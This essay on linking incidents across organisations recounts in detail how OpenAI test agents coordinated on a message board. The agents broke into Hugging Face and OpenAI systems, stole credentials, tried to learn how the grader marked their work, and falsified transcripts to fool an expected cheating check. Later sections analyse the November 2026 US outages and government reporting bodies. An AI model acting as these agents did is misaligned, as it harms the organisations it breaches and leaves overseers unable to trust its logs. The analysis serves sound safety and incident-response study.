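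Each time, OpenAI dealt with the immediate fault, but the leaders handling incidents did not grasp that agents were cooperating across separate runs, or why that mattered. Both senses of linkage blindness seem to apply within the company. Some people had information that others lacked, and those who had it did not always see what it meant. The test probably made the problem harder to recognize, because signs of an attack are less alarming when the software is supposed to be attacking something.

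OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but had focused it on internal coding work rather than research tests. OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying this attack, so it's weaker evidence of how the system would handle a future one.

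Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July gave OpenAI another chance to connect the incidents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Twelve days earlier, responders had found OpenAI's agents in control of an internal server, and Hugging Face was describing a swarm of agents that seemed to be running on security research software. Someone who knew both facts might have thought a connection unlikely, but even a 2% chance would have justified searching the package server for Hugging Face credentials, which agents had been posting there since 10 July.

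Such a search would have come too late to help Hugging Face, which had locked the agents out on 13 July. But a search on 17 July might have led OpenAI to stop the tests before 19 July, when agents used old and new access to get much deeper into its research network and reached hundreds of stored secrets.

The eventual discovery also involved some luck. The alert on 19 July came from attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which had not contributed to the intrusion at Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone that day, its staff would have had less reason to look for stolen credentials. Hugging Face might still have followed the server name back to OpenAI, but there is no way to know how long that would have taken.

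### How far the logs can be trusted

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

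Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how OpenAI would mark the test. OpenAI (2026) had first said, on 21 July, that the models were trying to steal solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they hoped to make a false solution look genuine. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. It judged that about 60% were mainly interested in the marking program and about 30% in solutions or other agents' records, but the researchers did not have time to check those classifications carefully. Hugging Face could not have discovered this motive from the stolen files alone.

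These findings depend on transcripts, and some agents had altered theirs. These agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated marker would check their transcripts for cheating, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the researchers examined contained falsified records of commands or their results.

All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious experiments, and the preparations for them were still visible. They found no case in which an agent had successfully rewritten an earlier part of its transcript. This makes the broad account of the attack more credible, and thousands of messages and Hugging Face's records also support that account. It is weaker evidence that anyone would notice more skilful tampering, because clumsy cases are the easiest to find.

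OpenAI, by contrast, concluded in its report that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its automated markers and monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues, who had not read that report before publishing their own, found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. These findings could both be true if the markers and monitors use a different record from those transcripts, but the two reports don't establish whether they do.

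The researchers had other reasons for caution. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control that they could feasibly have changed it. Several agents had also found other places to communicate. The researchers believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They saw no successful deletion of messages but could not rule it out.

The three researchers had far too much material to read in six days, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent had tried to change Hugging Face's code and had described the change as something harmless. The model reading the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

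The link between the two companies is much better established than these details, because each company recorded the matching traces separately. To create a false match, an agent would have needed to alter both companies' records consistently. Agreement between records is weaker evidence when both come from the same source. For example, OpenAI's transcripts and the researchers' analysis of them could contain the same error.

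### One actor or many?

About 95% of the 700 agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sharing a model did not by itself make them one actor. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the message board. Those that did could agree on goals, divide the work and pass on what they had learned.

The agents were quite organised. One took over research from another agent with the same task and sent hundreds of assignments to others. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to that agent. Agents adopted rules for pausing or vetoing actions. Some knowingly risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents leaving the shared work to others while concentrating on their own.

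But the group had no single commander. The agent that sent all those assignments was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, and only 25 of the 100 agents in the busiest hour appeared to have joined because of an assignment or division of labour. Agents ignored each other's holds and sometimes overwrote each other's work. One proposed a risky action, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. Another decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began digitally signing their messages to prove who had sent them.

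The practical test from the 2016 election was whether someone could have stopped every incident with an order. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time, including all eleven that the researchers' software had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity fell sharply, but the attack continued without any of those eleven until Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out the next day.

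OpenAI could have stopped all the incidents by ending the test, but it was not the coordinating cause because it was not directing the attack toward its own ends. The criterion for a coordinating cause must therefore require that the person giving the order can stop the incidents by changing the plan, not just by turning off the machines.

When linking incidents, investigators can reasonably treat the agents that attacked Hugging Face as one actor, just as people do with a company or a criminal gang. The agents worked towards a common aim and shared stolen credentials, so evidence about one could lead investigators to the others.

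Stopping one agent did not stop the rest. To contain them, OpenAI's responders had to disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They eventually shut down the whole family of research models involved. An investigator who attributed the attack to a single intruder might have stopped after finding one account.

### Other victims and a shared cause

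Before reaching Hugging Face, the agents had taken over a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud computing company. Hugging Face quickly noticed the connection and asked Modal on 13 July to lock the agents out, a week before it knew that OpenAI was involved. It could see that the attack was coming from the workspace, but this was only an intermediate stop.

OpenAI later found that agents had entered four accounts on four services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. Agents used two of the four to relay or store material and only read data in the other two. In late July, OpenAI was still finding such cases and notifying the services. Hugging Face knew that it had been broken into, but nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the owners of the storage account had noticed anything before then.

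Agents had also used leaked Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May. Hugging Face did not mention this in its July disclosure, and OpenAI described it in detail only in August. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected with the July attack. An investigator could easily have thought they were connected, because both involved the same victim, the same developer and leaked credentials.

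The incidents in May and July had something in common, even if no actor directed both. In each period, OpenAI had given agents tasks that they could not complete in the intended way, and its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around such obstacles. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the main research model while earlier agents were using a message board, so the model may have learned some of their habits.

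The second breach at OpenAI is a more difficult case. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found a stolen key and some tools that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of the package server. The key was a strong shared trace that correctly linked the two breaches, but it was not evidence that the earlier agents had planned the second one, because the new agents had simply found it.

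Similar behaviour can also appear without any such inheritance. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that, a day before naming its models, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Companies that train and test their models similarly may see the same behaviour, even if their agents have never communicated. Changing the training or removing the impossible tasks might then prevent more incidents than finding any one group's coordinator.

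## The US outages of November 2026

From 12 to 17 November 2026, email, air traffic control, banking and a classified intelligence network all failed in the United States. Politicians, security specialists and the public soon suspected a common cause, although nobody had fully explained the individual failures. They made the connection much sooner than OpenAI and Hugging Face, which had needed a week to discover that one group of agents was behind both of their breaches.

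| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 to 13 November | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and Copilot, for nearly 24 hours | A hidden defect in a summer update, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | Workday | Payroll and personnel software | A disaster recovery system that produced inconsistent data |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Radar and communications at 17 of 22 major control centres; no departures nationwide for about four hours | A router installation that flooded the network |
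| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Account access and transfers | A software bug in the bank's own hardware |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departures, briefly | An unspecified technology problem |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store, iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | A faulty internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | An unspecified technical problem |
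| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Its internal classified network | Scheduled maintenance |

Most of these details come from Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* and WFTV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Fox 32 Chicago's *Tech outages disrupt Chicago flights, email, banking and workplace tools* gives Workday's explanation.

The failures differed greatly in size. Microsoft's outage affected about 80% of Microsoft 365 customers, according to Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), and airlines cancelled about 9,200 flights on the day of the ground stop. Marriott's customers had trouble signing in to a website, a problem that would be unlikely to make national news in another week.

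### The ground stop

The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* puts the start of the problem at about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November. L3Harris, a defence contractor, owns and runs the network that failed.

In the first days, Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, blamed an overloaded, ageing system. Gulf News reported that The Wall Street Journal had pointed to outdated network hardware at a site in Arkansas and perhaps another in Texas. By Sunday, Duffy was blaming a router that L3Harris had installed in El Dorado, Arkansas. KUAF's *El Dorado router upgrade blamed for nationwide ground stop* (2026) quotes him as saying that the telephone company was retiring the old copper line there, which forced the FAA to move to fibre. On 17 November, Duffy said the root cause was still unclear.

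Three fuller accounts followed. On 30 November, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. On 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House committee that L3Harris had first tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. When a technician came back on 13 November, an undiscovered fault in the main fibre line interfered with the set-up. According to WPXI, Bedford said the technician "forced it through", which sent a flood of signals from a backup copper line across the network. On 2 December, Duffy told a Senate committee that the router itself was sound, but that L3Harris had configured it badly and put it in the wrong place, so messages went round in a loop.

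All three accounts could be largely true, since a faulty line might have exposed an incompatibility that a better configuration would have avoided. They differ mainly over who was to blame. L3Harris had asked the router's manufacturer to change its software, while Duffy called the failure "our vendor's error". He had already said he wanted to get away from L3Harris, and he was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. He also complained that L3Harris had not handed over its network logs. According to MeriTalk, the company replied that officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November. Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate.

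According to AVweb, Senator Maria Cantwell wanted to know why this installation had disrupted the whole network when 68 earlier ones had caused no trouble. That record is less puzzling than it sounds, because even if one installation in 50 goes badly wrong, 68 in a row will go well about a quarter of the time.

Bedford, Duffy and L3Harris all described ordinary work on the network going wrong, and none of them blamed an intruder or a security patch. For anyone trying to link the ground stop to the other outages, these points of agreement matter more than the argument over blame.

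### Who blamed what

Some people thought the outages were unrelated. Mark Giles is research director at the company that owns Downdetector, a website where people report outages. He told Fortune that the week looked like "a bit of a coincidence" (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). At a House hearing on 18 November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called the failures "separate service outages". Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said he had seen nothing to suggest that they were related.

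Officials consistently denied that the outages were a coordinated attack, but Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, thought the timing "too coincidental" to treat as routine. According to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026), he asked for a "red team" of intelligence professionals to challenge the official view and report to Congress by 1 December. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, told the Los Angeles Times that a common agent behind all the failures seemed very unlikely, but that nobody could rule it out.

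A third theory was that AI had overwhelmed old systems. On 16 November, Mullin told Fox News that someone in the technology industry had suggested to him that programs which write and repair their own code had set off a chain of further changes, too fast for older systems to handle. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that he also called the incidents unrelated.

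The organisations' accounts do not support this theory. Microsoft said that AI agents had not caused its outage. The FAA had started using an AI tool called SMART the day before the ground stop, so the tool was an obvious possible cause, but Duffy and the tool's maker both said it had played no part.

Clayton and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, offered a fourth explanation. AI now finds software flaws very quickly, so organisations are hurrying to install the updates, or patches, that fix them. Warner said the pace was straining systems that were not built for it. Clayton said that companies and agencies were patching and upgrading old systems, some of which were not coming back as expected.

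Clayton could call the outages separate and still explain them by a rush to patch, if "separate" meant only that no single fault or attacker connected them. Such a rush would be a shared cause with no actor behind it, and it would make failures more likely in many organisations at once.

### Which outages does patching explain?

*It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that by the week of the hearing, officials had publicly tied only the NSA outage to flaws found by AI. Clayton said the agency had been patching a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Mother Jones says researchers found the flaw with a lot of help from AI, but the news outlet The Record reported that this was still unknown.

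The evidence for the other seven is weaker. The FAA was not installing a security patch but replacing a copper line that the telephone company no longer wanted to maintain. Microsoft traced its defect to an update it had begun installing over the summer, but did not say what the update was for. It also mentioned an earlier upgrade to network capacity, which suggests security was not the only reason for the changes. Apple did not explain the purpose of its faulty update. JPMorgan and Workday described faults without mentioning patches, and United and Marriott gave almost no details.

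Some reporters had sources who went further. In *AI models are propelling rapid growth and revealing vulnerabilities*, McLaughlin (2026) said on NPR that most of the prominent outages were glitches from planned updates to fix security flaws. Two unnamed people told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW much the same. These sources may know things that the companies have not published, but the published causes support failed updates in general more strongly than failed security updates.

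That distinction matters because failed updates also cause many outages in ordinary times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of large outages normally follow an internal change, and that 90% would during a rush to patch. Learning that an outage followed such a change then gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in favour of the rush.

There is a real rush to fix software flaws. Microsoft's November security release dealt with 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). But the risk of breaking something comes from installing patches, and one patch can fix many flaws. Help Net Security reports that 114% more known flaws had already been published in 2026 than in all of 2025, while the number of patches in one large catalogue had risen by only 22%.

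Downdetector's figures also fit poorly with the patching explanation. Leaving aside the pandemic years, outages in its American and British data have become rarer since about 2022. There were also few outages in October 2026, even though security staff were working overtime that month on a wave of newly discovered flaws that they called "Black October". Patches from that month could still have caused outages later, since Microsoft's defect went unnoticed from the summer until heavy traffic exposed it.

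Patching could also have contributed indirectly, by leaving engineers less time to test other changes. The Observer's columnist, who works with technology executives, believes this pressure contributed to some of the outages, but admits having no inside knowledge of any of them. This would be hard to confirm from outside, because a company can describe exactly how a router failed without mentioning how much other work its staff had that month.

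### How improbable was the week?

T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company in Utah, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable". Testing that claim requires an average rate of outages and a rule for deciding which ones to count.

If outages happen independently at an average rate of λ a week, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k outages in a week:

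P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

Suppose outages average 1.5 a week, an invented figure. The probability of five or fewer in a given week is then about 99.55%, leaving 0.45% for six or more. That is one week in about 220, so Marlin's claim is reasonable for a week chosen in advance. But the probability that at least one of the 52 weeks in a year has six or more outages is 1 − 0.9955^52, or about 21%.

Counting outages by fixed calendar weeks makes the cluster look rarer than it was. The eight outages ran from a Thursday to the following Tuesday, so a Monday-to-Sunday count would have put three in one week and five in the next, and neither week would have reached six. They look like one cluster because people were willing to consider any few days in a row. If any seven-day run counts, the chance of at least one run in the year with six or more outages rises to roughly 56%.

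The choice of which outages to count can change the answer just as much:

| Outages in the count | Average per week | Number in this cluster | Probability in a given week | Probability of at least one such week in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large outages, by Downdetector's definition | 1.1 | 4 | 2.6% | 74% |
| Six prominent outages | 1.5 | 6 | 0.45% | 21% |
| All eight, with the same average | 1.5 | 8 | 0.017% | 0.9% |
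| All eight, with a higher average to match | 3 | 8 | 1.2% | 46% |

Only the first row uses real data. Downdetector defines a large outage as more than 50,000 American reports about one company in a day, and it records "a little more than" one a week, for which 1.1 is a rough figure. The third row contains an easily made mistake, since anyone who adds Marriott's sign-in trouble to the count must also add past failures of that size to the average. That is impossible for the NSA's internal network, because outsiders don't know how often it fails.

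A single fault can also look like several. On 16 November, customers reported trouble at Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank, and Chase's owner, JPMorgan, said that its bug was delaying some transactions with other banks. Counting four outages might therefore have meant counting one fault four times. The same problem affects Downdetector's figure for 17 November, when it flagged 67 American services, compared with 16 on a typical day. Many services depend on the same systems and fail together, so the increase could be due to chance, even though 67 independent faults almost certainly could not.

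The Poisson formula also understates how often bad weeks occur, because large outages cluster more than it predicts. Downdetector recorded two other weeks in the past year with more than four large outages, one of which was Christmas week. At an average of 1.1 a week, such a week should occur only about once in three and a half years. Some of the clustering may come from shared conditions that nobody arranges, such as heavy holiday traffic.

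Marlin suggested a common vendor, update or dependency, which might include AI, but did not conclude that the outages were an attack. Airlines, banks and agencies rely on many of the same suppliers, but the published explanations for these outages do not identify a shared one.

The rush to patch could explain the outages even without a common supplier. Suppose it doubled the average from 1.5 to 3 outages a week. The probability of six or more in a given week would then be 8.4%, about 19 times the probability at the old average. But that ratio comes from choosing the worst week. Downdetector's count for the previous 30 days was typical, which fits an unchanged average better than a doubled one.

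### Ruling out an attack before finding the cause

A smaller cluster of outages in 2015 had caused similar alarm. On one day, United Airlines grounded its flights, the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading and The Wall Street Journal's website failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *United, NYSE, WSJ Outages* describes people asking whether China was responsible. Officials denied that day that the outages were a cyberattack, and United blamed a faulty router, according to Cargo Business News.

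Officials and companies were almost as quick to deny an attack in 2026. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, objected that they were denying one while admitting they did not know the cause.

Responders can rule out one cause without knowing the real one. Firefighters who find that a house had no gas supply can rule out a gas explosion before they know what started the fire. But ruling out an attack takes evidence against one, and in the first hours responders may have only a lack of evidence for one.

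Mullin was careful about this difference on the day of the ground stop. Jalopnik's *FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop Definitely Not Because Of New AI* reports that he saw no indication of an attack but said that "we can't rule out anything at this point". Three days later, he was 98% certain that the country was not seeing a cyberattack, since nobody had claimed responsibility and officials had found no suspicious traffic or signs of intruders entering or leaving.

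The lack of a claim of responsibility is weak evidence against an attack, since the poisoners in Oregon had not claimed responsibility either. The lack of any trace of intruders is stronger evidence, if investigators have already examined the right machines. On 15 November, the day before Mullin's interview, engineers were still testing two routers from the FAA's network, and the FBI was helping with the investigation, according to Fox 4 News' *FAA ground stop*.

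At the hearing on 18 November, FBI deputy director Christopher Raia said there was "no indication whatsoever" of malicious activity, but that the bureau would keep working with companies as a precaution. CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* also quotes Clayton, who went further and said that, based on what officials knew that day, the outages "are not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack".

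By December, the accounts of the ground stop supported the officials, but that doesn't show that their confidence was justified in November, when they had less evidence. In *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* (Sunnucks, 2026), Bri Frost, who works for a cybersecurity company, said that an early denial can reduce trust even if it turns out to be right. Raia mostly avoided this problem by describing what the FBI had found and saying that it was still looking.

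People also had a new reason to worry about attacks, because on the day of the ground stop the FBI warned companies about ARTEX, freely available software that uses a language model to automate much of a computer break-in. Criminals and state-aligned hackers had been using it since at least August against banks, hospitals, energy companies, governments and others. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

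The warning made AI-assisted attacks in general more plausible, but it was not evidence about these outages. The FBI described a tool for breaking into networks and stealing data, and did not connect it with any of the eight failures. Finding ARTEX in several of the incidents would also have been weak evidence of a common source, because many unrelated groups were using it.

### Fear and official attention

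The outages frightened people even though there was no known attacker. Downdetector received 6.4 million American reports in seven days, four times the usual number. Conspiracy theories spread on social media, including some that linked a blackout to a test of the national emergency alert system planned for 17 November. A reporter asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, whether residents should stock up on food and toilet paper, and he replied that "we should always be saving up for a rainy day". An analyst who noticed a surge of rumours that week could have explained it without assuming that a propagandist was behind it.

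The outages also took up a lot of officials' time. They dominated the House committee's annual hearing on threats to the country (Lonsdorf, 2026, *Markwayne Mullin testifies before Congress after series of nationwide tech outages*). Members also raised other dangers, including reports that groups linked to Iran might be planning chemical or radiological attacks on senior officials. A banking regulator sent inquiries to lenders (The Business Times, 2026, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*).

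McLaughlin reported that cyber incident responders were exhausted and could not keep up with calls, because criminals were also using AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps companies protect essential systems, had lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration. KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration* notes that the agency had also had no Senate-confirmed leader in that time.

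The explanation officials chose also affected what they should ask companies to do. If hackers were exploiting known flaws, companies would have reason to install patches faster. But if hurried patches were causing the outages, companies would need to test them for longer, which would leave the flaws open in the meantime. Of the roughly 100,000 flaws published in 2026, researchers knew of 1,363 that attackers had used. Whichever explanation was right, companies could patch those flaws quickly and test the other patches more carefully.

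Mullin suggested that companies tell customers before taking systems offline for large updates. He said the government was not pressuring them to do so. Advance notice would also help investigators decide whether outages are related, because they could check each new failure against a list of planned work.

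## Bodies and proposals for joining reports across agencies

A list of planned maintenance would help investigators compare one outage with another. Comparing an outage with an outbreak or a network of false accounts would require someone to receive reports about all three. Several American offices receive some of these reports, but none seems to be responsible for searching all three kinds for a shared trace.

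The belief that governments need offices to combine warnings owes much to the attacks of 11 September 2001. That July, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters in a memo about an "inordinate number" of people of interest at Arizona flight schools. In August, agents in Minneapolis who did not know about the memo arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student they suspected of planning a hijacking. The CIA had information about two al-Qaeda members who had entered the country. In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team.

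The commission also blamed a failure of imagination, though it acknowledged that hindsight makes the important warnings easier to pick out. Those warnings were in some ways easy to combine, because the Phoenix and Minneapolis files both involved flight schools. A hospital's report on a strange fever and a power company's report on a failed substation share no such subject, so sending them to the same person would achieve less.

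### Where health reports go

Congress created the National Biosurveillance Integration Center (NBIC) in 2007, in the law that carried out the commission's recommendations. NBIC, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), combines information about human, animal and plant health, food and the environment so that officials notice a dangerous outbreak early. GAO's *Biodefense* (2023) describes software that gathers about 15,000 articles a day, a daily call with around 40 people from different agencies, and a daily list of outbreaks sent to some 1,500 federal recipients. NBIC did this with six federal employees and about 30 contractors.

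NBIC's main difficulty has been getting data. The CDC collects records from states and hospitals under agreements that bar it from passing the raw data to other agencies. CDC officials told GAO that renegotiating each agreement would be impractical, so NBIC takes CDC figures from public websites. It has filled some gaps with combined medical data from the Department of Veterans Affairs and with ambulance records it buys. NBIC also wanted each of its federal partners to send a staff member. In 2023 it had three such liaisons, while 16 agencies sat on its advisory board.

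Officials at 11 of the 12 agencies GAO interviewed said they used NBIC's reports, along with other sources, to keep up with outbreaks. This is evidence that the reports are useful, but not that NBIC would notice an unusual outbreak before anyone else. GAO also found that NBIC's plans lacked clear measures of performance.

In the three-part case, NBIC is limited more by its subject matter than by its size. The U.S. Code mentions consultation with the director of national intelligence, but the data NBIC must combine are all biological. Its analysts could flag the outbreak as strange without seeing the name of a server or a false account.

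In 2026 Congress closed DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which had housed NBIC, and divided its work among other parts of the department. Legis1 reports that the administration had requested this. NBIC moved to the Office of the Secretary, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*. The committee told DHS to appoint a coordinator for the threats the office had handled and to explain within 90 days how it would prevent any loss of function.

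In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, Coyle (2026) expected the change to weaken this work within DHS, because a civil service coordinator has less standing than the assistant secretary who used to run the office. That assistant secretary had also chaired NBIC's advisory board. But NBIC is now closer to the secretary, who also oversees the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The secretary's office could therefore receive both reports of an outbreak and reports of hacked power companies.

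The reports could also be combined at the Department of Homeland Security's National Operations Center, which maintains an overall picture of emergencies for the federal government. But a summary that lists an outbreak in four cities and power failures in three leaves out the account numbers and server names that might connect them. Without such a link, the three sets of incidents are only weak evidence of a single actor.

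GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) reports that experts at a 2025 roundtable said nobody has the authority to make everyone cooperate, even among health agencies. Officials pointed to a newer unit that brings together the CDC and the departments responsible for livestock and wildlife. The unit had planned a working group on surveillance across agencies, but paused it to deal with other priorities, including a parasite that attacks livestock.

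### The FBI and the intelligence centres

The FBI may be the agency most likely to bring the details together, because it investigates bioterrorism, computer intrusions and covert foreign influence. It has also published a handbook with the CDC on joint criminal and epidemiological investigations, and it has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction in each field office. Health officials can call that coordinator about a suspicious outbreak and then interview patients jointly with the FBI. In Oregon in 1984, this might have led investigators to examine the salad bar outbreak and the commissioners' illness together.

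But a joint investigation usually begins after somebody suspects a crime, and most health officials would first treat a new disease as natural. Even after a joint investigation began, the FBI would have to compare its outbreak file with the files of agents who work on hacking and foreign influence. The Phoenix memo shows how hard that can be even within one agency, since the Phoenix and Minneapolis agents both worked for the FBI.

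The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once had separate centres for different kinds of threat. The Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center dealt with hacking, the Foreign Malign Influence Center with propaganda and election interference, and the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center with biological threats. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced plans to cut the office's staff by more than 40% and to close these centres or fold their work into other parts of the office. She argued that the centres duplicated work done elsewhere.

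This could make linking incidents easier or harder. Analysts of cyber threats and analysts of foreign influence may talk more if they work for the same manager. But each centre gave other agencies an obvious place to send a puzzling report, and a smaller staff has less time to check connections that will probably turn out to be nothing. All three centres also depended mainly on intelligence about foreign actors, which might not have included an AI system that no state controlled.

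The White House has lost capacity too. Its pandemic preparedness office peaked at 15 employees in 2024 and was empty from mid-2025. NOTUS reports that the office now has one health official, and that the National Security Council has a second biosecurity specialist. A former official doubted that anybody could run the office as "an army of one". Two people are too few to search other agencies' files every day, though they can pass on a warning.

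Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor, also chairs the White House Super Intelligence Task Force, so intelligence about foreign influence and reports about dangerous AI could now reach the same person. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to him on 18 November 2026, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). They listed flaws in PHP, disrupted banking services and data breaches at Japanese companies, and asked for better defensive tools and security standards for AI agents. These are all cyber matters, and if the task force concentrates on them too, it would hear about a strange outbreak only if someone already suspected that AI was involved.

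### A European comparison

The European Union's Hybrid Fusion Cell comes closer to covering all three strands. The EU created it within its diplomatic service in 2016 to analyse "hybrid threats", which are hostile campaigns that mix methods such as cyberattacks, disinformation and sabotage. In 2018, EU leaders announced that they would add specialists in cyber threats and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

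Analysts there expect a hostile actor to use several methods at once, so they are more likely than a health department to ask whether an outbreak and an outage are connected. That expectation may also make them quicker to link unrelated incidents. They depend on what member states choose to share, because each government remains responsible for its own national security. They would not automatically receive a French hospital's records or a Polish power company's logs.

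### Incident reports from AI developers

Some governments have approached the problem from the other end by requiring AI developers to report serious incidents.

| Law | Who reports | How fast | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most computationally demanding models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |
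| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

A developer can report an incident only after noticing it. OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an AI system running a secret campaign would presumably try to stay hidden for longer. If the system were a freely downloadable model running on someone else's machines, its developer might never see what it was doing.

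The definitions also leave gaps. California's law covers four kinds of incident. Three require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A network of false accounts or a payment failure that hurts nobody would probably not count. A developer could therefore know that its model was behind those two strands and still have no duty to report them.

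None of the three laws requires the recipient of a report to compare it with hospital or outage data. California's office is the best placed to do so because it also coordinates the state's disaster response, and it may pass reports to federal agencies. A financial regulator in New York would have less reason to receive reports of illness. Even a late report could help investigators. An account name from a developer's records could be the shared trace they lacked, if somebody searched for it in the other files.

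### Easterly's weekly council

In August 2026 Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed that the federal government convene an AI risks council every week. Technical leaders from the main AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of freely downloadable and Chinese models. Her essay, published in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), compares recent AI incidents with the warnings before the 11 September attacks.

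The council would ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind these signals was, and what the government should do now if that story were true. Each week it would write a classified assessment of the leading scenarios, the evidence for and against them, and what remained unknown. One White House official would receive it and be responsible for deciding what to do next.

Easterly says this would need no new agency or law. She cites as a model the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brought companies and officials together at CISA while she ran the agency. By October 2024 the collaborative had held two exercises on AI security incidents and was planning a guide to sharing information during such incidents, according to FedScoop's *CISA official* (2024). She admits that it was imperfect and argues that it lacked a regular schedule and a reader with the power to act.

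The council would help most with comparing incidents. If it had existed in July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face might have described their problems at the same meeting. It would also reveal when different companies' agents behaved alike. Easterly mentions an Anthropic agent that used invented identities while trying to plant malicious code in open-source software. Any similarity between that incident and OpenAI's would be worth knowing about even if nobody had coordinated them.

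Her plan includes no health departments, hospitals or social media platforms. It represents infrastructure operators only indirectly, through intelligence and security officials who would know about some attacks on infrastructure. The outbreak would come up only if one of those officials had already connected it with AI. A week between meetings is also long, given that OpenAI's agents prepared and carried out most of their attack in five days.

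Looking for the most dangerous story would also produce false links. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the council reviews 20 incidents a week, which makes 190 possible pairs. If one unrelated pair in 1,000 shares a striking detail by chance, the council will find about ten false links a year. If it also finds one true link a year, about ten of every eleven links it finds will be false.

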